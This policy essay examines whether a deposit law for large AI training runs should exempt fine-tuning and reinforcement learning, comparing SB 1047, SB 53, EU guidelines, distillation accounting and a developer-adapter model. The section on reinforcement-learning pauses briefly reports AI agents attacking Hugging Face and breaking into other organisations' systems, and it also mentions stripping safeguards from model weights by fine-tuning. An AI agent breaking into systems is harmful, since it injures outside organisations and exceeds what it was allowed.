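A law that requires deposits for large training runs has to specify whether it also covers later work on a finished model, such as fine-tuning. A legislature might deliberately exempt that work, on the argument that new large runs create most of the danger because nobody knows beforehand what a bigger model will be able to do. A deposit would make those runs more expensive, so developers would put more money into the models they already have. Fine-tuning would then make those models safer, or at least more useful without much added risk.

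The argument holds only if all of these claims are true. The claim about developers' spending is the easiest to check, because the running example contains the numbers.

### How strongly a deposit would push developers

With a perfect refund test, the $500 million deposit costs the developer about $125 million, or 6 per cent of the $2 billion run. This consists of $35 million of extra safety work, $50 million of expected forfeiture and $40 million of carrying cost.

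Suppose the developer expects the new run to make a profit of $3 billion, before counting the deposit's $125 million cost. If fine-tuning is exempt, the deposit changes the developer's choice only if spending the money on an existing model would make a profit between $2.875 billion and $3 billion. Few pairs of projects are that close. Fine-tuning an old model could also lower the developer's chance of being first to a new capability. If being first is worth $20 billion, each percentage point lost costs $200 million on average, which is more than the deposit costs.

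A newcomer has a stronger reason to switch. At the higher cost of capital assumed earlier, its carrying cost would be $210 million over two years and its total cost $295 million, or nearly 15 per cent of the run's cost. But a newcomer usually has no large model of its own to improve. It would have to start from weights another company published, so the exemption might lead some would-be frontier developers to adapt other companies' models instead.

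Instead of a large run, a developer could fine-tune an existing model, train a new one just below the compute threshold, or use its chips to serve more customers.

A saving of $125 million is therefore too small to change most companies' plans, but it is large enough to make them describe more of their training as fine-tuning. The legal definition of fine-tuning matters more than the 6 per cent, because a developer that could start its next model from last year's weights and call the whole job fine-tuning would avoid the deposit while doing much the same work.

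### What post-training buys

*Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (Ohm, 2024) offers some support for the claim that fine-tuning makes models safer. It compares four ways of shaping a model's behaviour: pretraining, fine-tuning, the instructions in a user's prompt, and filters on inputs and outputs. Ohm recommends that lawmakers and judges concentrate on fine-tuning for many problems, because it changes the model more lastingly than a prompt does and is cheaper and more precise than pretraining. He cites research on bias suggesting that removing offensive material from the pretraining data can leave a model less powerful and still biased, so it may be better to correct the model afterwards.

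Ohm put the cost of fine-tuning at anything from a few dollars to millions. Developers have since begun to use post-training on a much larger scale, to give models new abilities as well as to improve their behavior. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much computing in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed better ways to train models to reason at length, which made tripling the computing used in post-training at least as useful as tripling it in pretraining.

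Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks. The exact figures are uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to follow the trend of earlier GPT models.

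In this illustration, a deposit of 25 per cent of the pretraining cost would be $50 million for the older kind of model and $5 million for the newer kind, even though the two perform equally well. An exemption would add little to the reasons developers already had for switching. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Adding 6 per cent to the $400 million would raise it to about $425 million, which hardly affects the comparison.

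Epoch AI expected post-training compute to grow, citing an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and an exemption designed for a small finishing stage would cover half of the model's training compute. Epoch expected the growth to slow within about a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

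Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every major law on frontier AI relied on pretraining being the main source of new abilities. Pretraining is easier to regulate because it requires scarce chips and because developers can roughly predict a model's performance from the amount of data and computing. If progress came from reasoning methods and artificial data instead, regulators would have more companies to watch and less warning of what their models could do. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which may have been too pessimistic, since the largest runs have kept growing. But he also expected some form of scaling to return, and his warning applies whenever a law counts only one of several ways to improve a model.

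Developers have treated reinforcement learning as risky enough to pause. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployed models. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

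During reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, a model may write code and use tools, so it can do damage before training ends. A blanket exemption for fine-tuning would have let OpenAI proceed without a deposit on the run it held back. The pauses make it hard to argue that work on an existing model is safe enough to ignore. But both came soon after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so they do not prove that reinforcement learning is generally more dangerous than pretraining.

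The exemption would also do nothing to direct the money towards safety. A developer that moved $100 million from pretraining to post-training could spend it on making the model refuse dangerous requests or on improving its programming ability, which customers pay for more readily.

The argument for an exemption is much stronger for small, narrow changes. Fine-tuning a well-tested model on a law firm's contracts is unlikely to teach it to make weapons, and testers and users will already have found many of the original model's faults. Exempting such work would spare thousands of companies some paperwork at little risk. But it is hard to write a rule that separates it from a $500 million reinforcement-learning run.

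### How existing laws count later training

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the bill's text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At the price used earlier, $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, that much computing costs $60 million, so fine-tuning that met the FLOP threshold would usually have met the cost threshold too.

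The bill also covered smaller changes. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, describes a version in which a copy with less fine-tuning counted as a "derivative" of the original model. The bill barred developers from releasing the original or a derivative if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Copies with other kinds of post-training were also derivatives, apparently no matter how much computing the training used. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Lawyers could have disagreed over whether that included reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts.

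SB 53, which did become law in California, avoids that argument. It counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a single threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would count computing in much the same way. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the state has since amended the act.

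The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer's changes to its own model differently from an outsider's. Anything the developer does to the model after its large pretraining run begins counts as part of the same model. An outsider becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the AI Act.

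The EU can treat ten years of upgrades as one model because its safety duties continue for the model's whole life. But a deposit is paid once and eventually refunded. If a deposit law copied only the EU definition, a developer could pay once and then retrain the model indefinitely, as oil companies added wells under a blanket bond.

The rules also differ in how they treat successive modifications. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then modifies it three times, using 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each time. Together, the modifications cost $540 million and use 90 per cent as much compute as the original training.

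| Counting rule | Effect of each modification |
|---|---|
| A separate 10²⁶ threshold for each piece of training | None |
| More than a third of the original training, the EU test for outsiders | None, because a third is 10²⁶ |
| At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as in SB 1047 | Creates a new covered model |
| A running total above 10²⁶, as in SB 53 | None, because the model was already covered |

A running total works well for a small model that grows past the threshold. But once a model has passed it, the developer owes nothing more for further training unless the deposit rises with the total. If the deposit is 25 per cent of the cost, the three modifications would add $135 million to it.

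### Distillation and what else to count

Even a running total depends on which computing is counted toward the model. With the distillation loophole described earlier, a developer can leave out the training of the "teacher" model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier give the example of DeepSeek-V3 in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. DeepSeek reported that the model's direct development cost less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model it had distilled from to improve V3.

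In a hypothetical case, a teacher model with 3 trillion parameters took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Generating 10 trillion tokens of training data with it takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at about two FLOP per parameter per token. Training a student model with 200 billion parameters on that data takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵. The total is 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the teacher's own training, which is below a 10²⁶ threshold, and about 1.07 × 10²⁷ with it, which is above the threshold.

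The European Commission would use the smaller figure, because its guidelines exclude the computing used to train a teacher model. They count the computing used to generate synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away, unless the data is public. The developer in this example could therefore cut its total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by publishing the teacher's output.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for closing such loopholes:

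- count everything the developer spends on a model, including teachers and abandoned versions,
- leave out free resources that others have already published,
- leave out work done only to reduce risks to society,
- accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable,
- require an itemised report that an auditor can check,
- set separate thresholds for cost and computing, either of which is enough to bring a model under the rules,
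- update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

The exception for published resources also has a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished base model and then claim it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before it began work on the new model. Six months is a long delay at the frontier, but the rule would have little effect on a company that publishes its base models anyway and improves them a year later.

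Abandoned versions are harder to count toward a deposit, because the developer has to pay before it knows which experiments will fail. They may also use more computing than the final run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or customers. If every experiment counted, the deposit would depend on the company's whole research budget. The Commission excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and a deposit law could reasonably do the same. The law should still count the computing used for teacher models and private synthetic data, because they contribute directly to the finished model.

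The law could count the teacher's computing without charging for it twice. If the same company had already paid a deposit on the teacher, the law could hold that deposit until the student passed its own tests and require a new one only for the new computing. If the teacher belonged to someone else, the developer would count the queries it had bought and estimate the computing from their price. Without these rules, a company could train a very dangerous teacher, never release it, recover its deposit and sell an uninspected student.

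### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that fine-tune a model did not create it. Asking each of them for a deposit would be impractical, but exempting them also affects the original developer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI model for a particular market. The developer chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the adapter can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

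In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results for four hypothetical rules:

| Minimum safety level | Safety added by the developer | Safety added by the adapter | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
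| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Requiring the adapter to reach at least 0.4 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. The adapter must now meet the minimum whatever happens, so the developer stops doing safety work and leaves it all to the adapter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak minimum has this effect for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

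Legally requiring both companies to do a minimum amount of safety work can leave both better off. Each would like the other to do more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so unless the law requires it.

A deposit that only the original developer pays is most like the third rule in the table, under which the product's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though the adapter is exempt. Tsoy's model, described earlier, is less encouraging because its firms cut their own safety work when the provider does more. Both models support placing the main duty on the original developer or on both companies, not on the adapter alone.

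However, in this version of the model the adapter can only add safety. In reality, someone with a copy of an AI model's weights can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, often without much computing power. This version also assumes that the companies earn more from a safer product, which is plausible for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers but less plausible for a precaution against biological weapons that no customer notices.

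The EU's one-third test would be too generous to outsiders in a deposit law. An outsider could spend about $667 million modifying a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP without reaching the threshold. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage work on small ones. That is sensible for documentation, but the absolute size of the outsider's project matters more for a deposit. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover any project costing about $60 million or more.

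The EU test also has an exception for cases where an outsider cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. The limit for modifying a systemic-risk model then falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which in this example would be a hundred times lower than the usual limit. Since many developers keep their figures secret, two companies making the same change could face very different rules.

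When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer still controls the weights and can inspect the result, so it is reasonable to count the fine-tuning as the developer's. The European Commission similarly suggests that control of the weights may help decide who is responsible for a modification.

### Three ways to write the exemption

A legislature could exempt all later training, exempt it up to a limit, or exempt only safety work.

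A full exemption is the simplest rule and the easiest to abuse. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, and then add 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning. It would owe no deposit on a model with nearly as much training compute as the one in the running example. Developers would also have a reason to pretrain large models just before the law took effect, then spend years fine-tuning them.

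A limit on cumulative computing would prevent this. For example, a developer could use up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model after its last deposit without owing anything more. Beyond that, it would deposit 25 per cent of the cost of all the later training. The count would restart only after the developer had paid, so three modifications of 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would each require a payment. The count would also include computing used for teacher models and private data.

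A developer could still understate how much computing it used. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a company that reported 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 3.9 × 10²⁵. A deposit law could accept such an estimate beforehand and correct it afterwards from the computing supplier's records.

A more serious weakness is that a small amount of computing can sometimes make a large difference. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of better post-training replaced $180 million of pretraining. Any practical limit that covered a $2 million project would also cover a great deal of harmless work. The law should therefore exempt small modifications from the extra deposit but not from testing. If an upgraded model failed its tests or caused an incident, the developer could lose the money it had already deposited.

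That works only while the account holds money. Under the staged refund described earlier, the developer gets its last $150 million back two years after the audit. If it is still substantially upgrading the model then, the law could delay that refund until the upgrades stop. Casper and colleagues mention that lawmakers may want to regulate "model families" instead of individual models, and one account for each family would suit this rule.

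Exempting only safety work best fits the purpose of a deposit. Casper and colleagues would exclude work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, removing child abuse images from its data and testing it for national security risks. The developer would have to give an auditor a rigorous justification that the work reduced risk without making the model more capable.

Many projects improve both safety and capabilities. Training a model to check its own work, for example, may reduce harmful mistakes but also make it better at breaking into computers. If a developer passed off $500 million of reinforcement learning as safety work, it would save about $31 million at the 6 per cent calculated earlier. An independent evaluator could test the model's dangerous abilities before and after the work, and the exemption would lapse if those abilities had clearly improved. The developer might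 still hide some of the improvement until after the second test, so the evaluator would also need the training records.

| Exemption | Likeliest abuse | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| All later training | Pretraining a small model, then adding unlimited reinforcement learning | None without limiting the exemption |
| Later training up to a fixed total | Understating the computing, or making large gains with very little of it | Supplier records, and tests after every substantial upgrade |
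| Safety work only | Relabelling work that makes the model more capable | Tests before and after, and an auditor with access to the training records |

The safety exemption can be strict, because rejecting a doubtful claim would do little to discourage real safety work. If the $35 million of extra safety work in the running example were all computing and did not qualify, the deposit on it would cost the developer only about $2 million. An auditor who accepted a false claim, however, could leave hundreds of millions of dollars of new training without a deposit.
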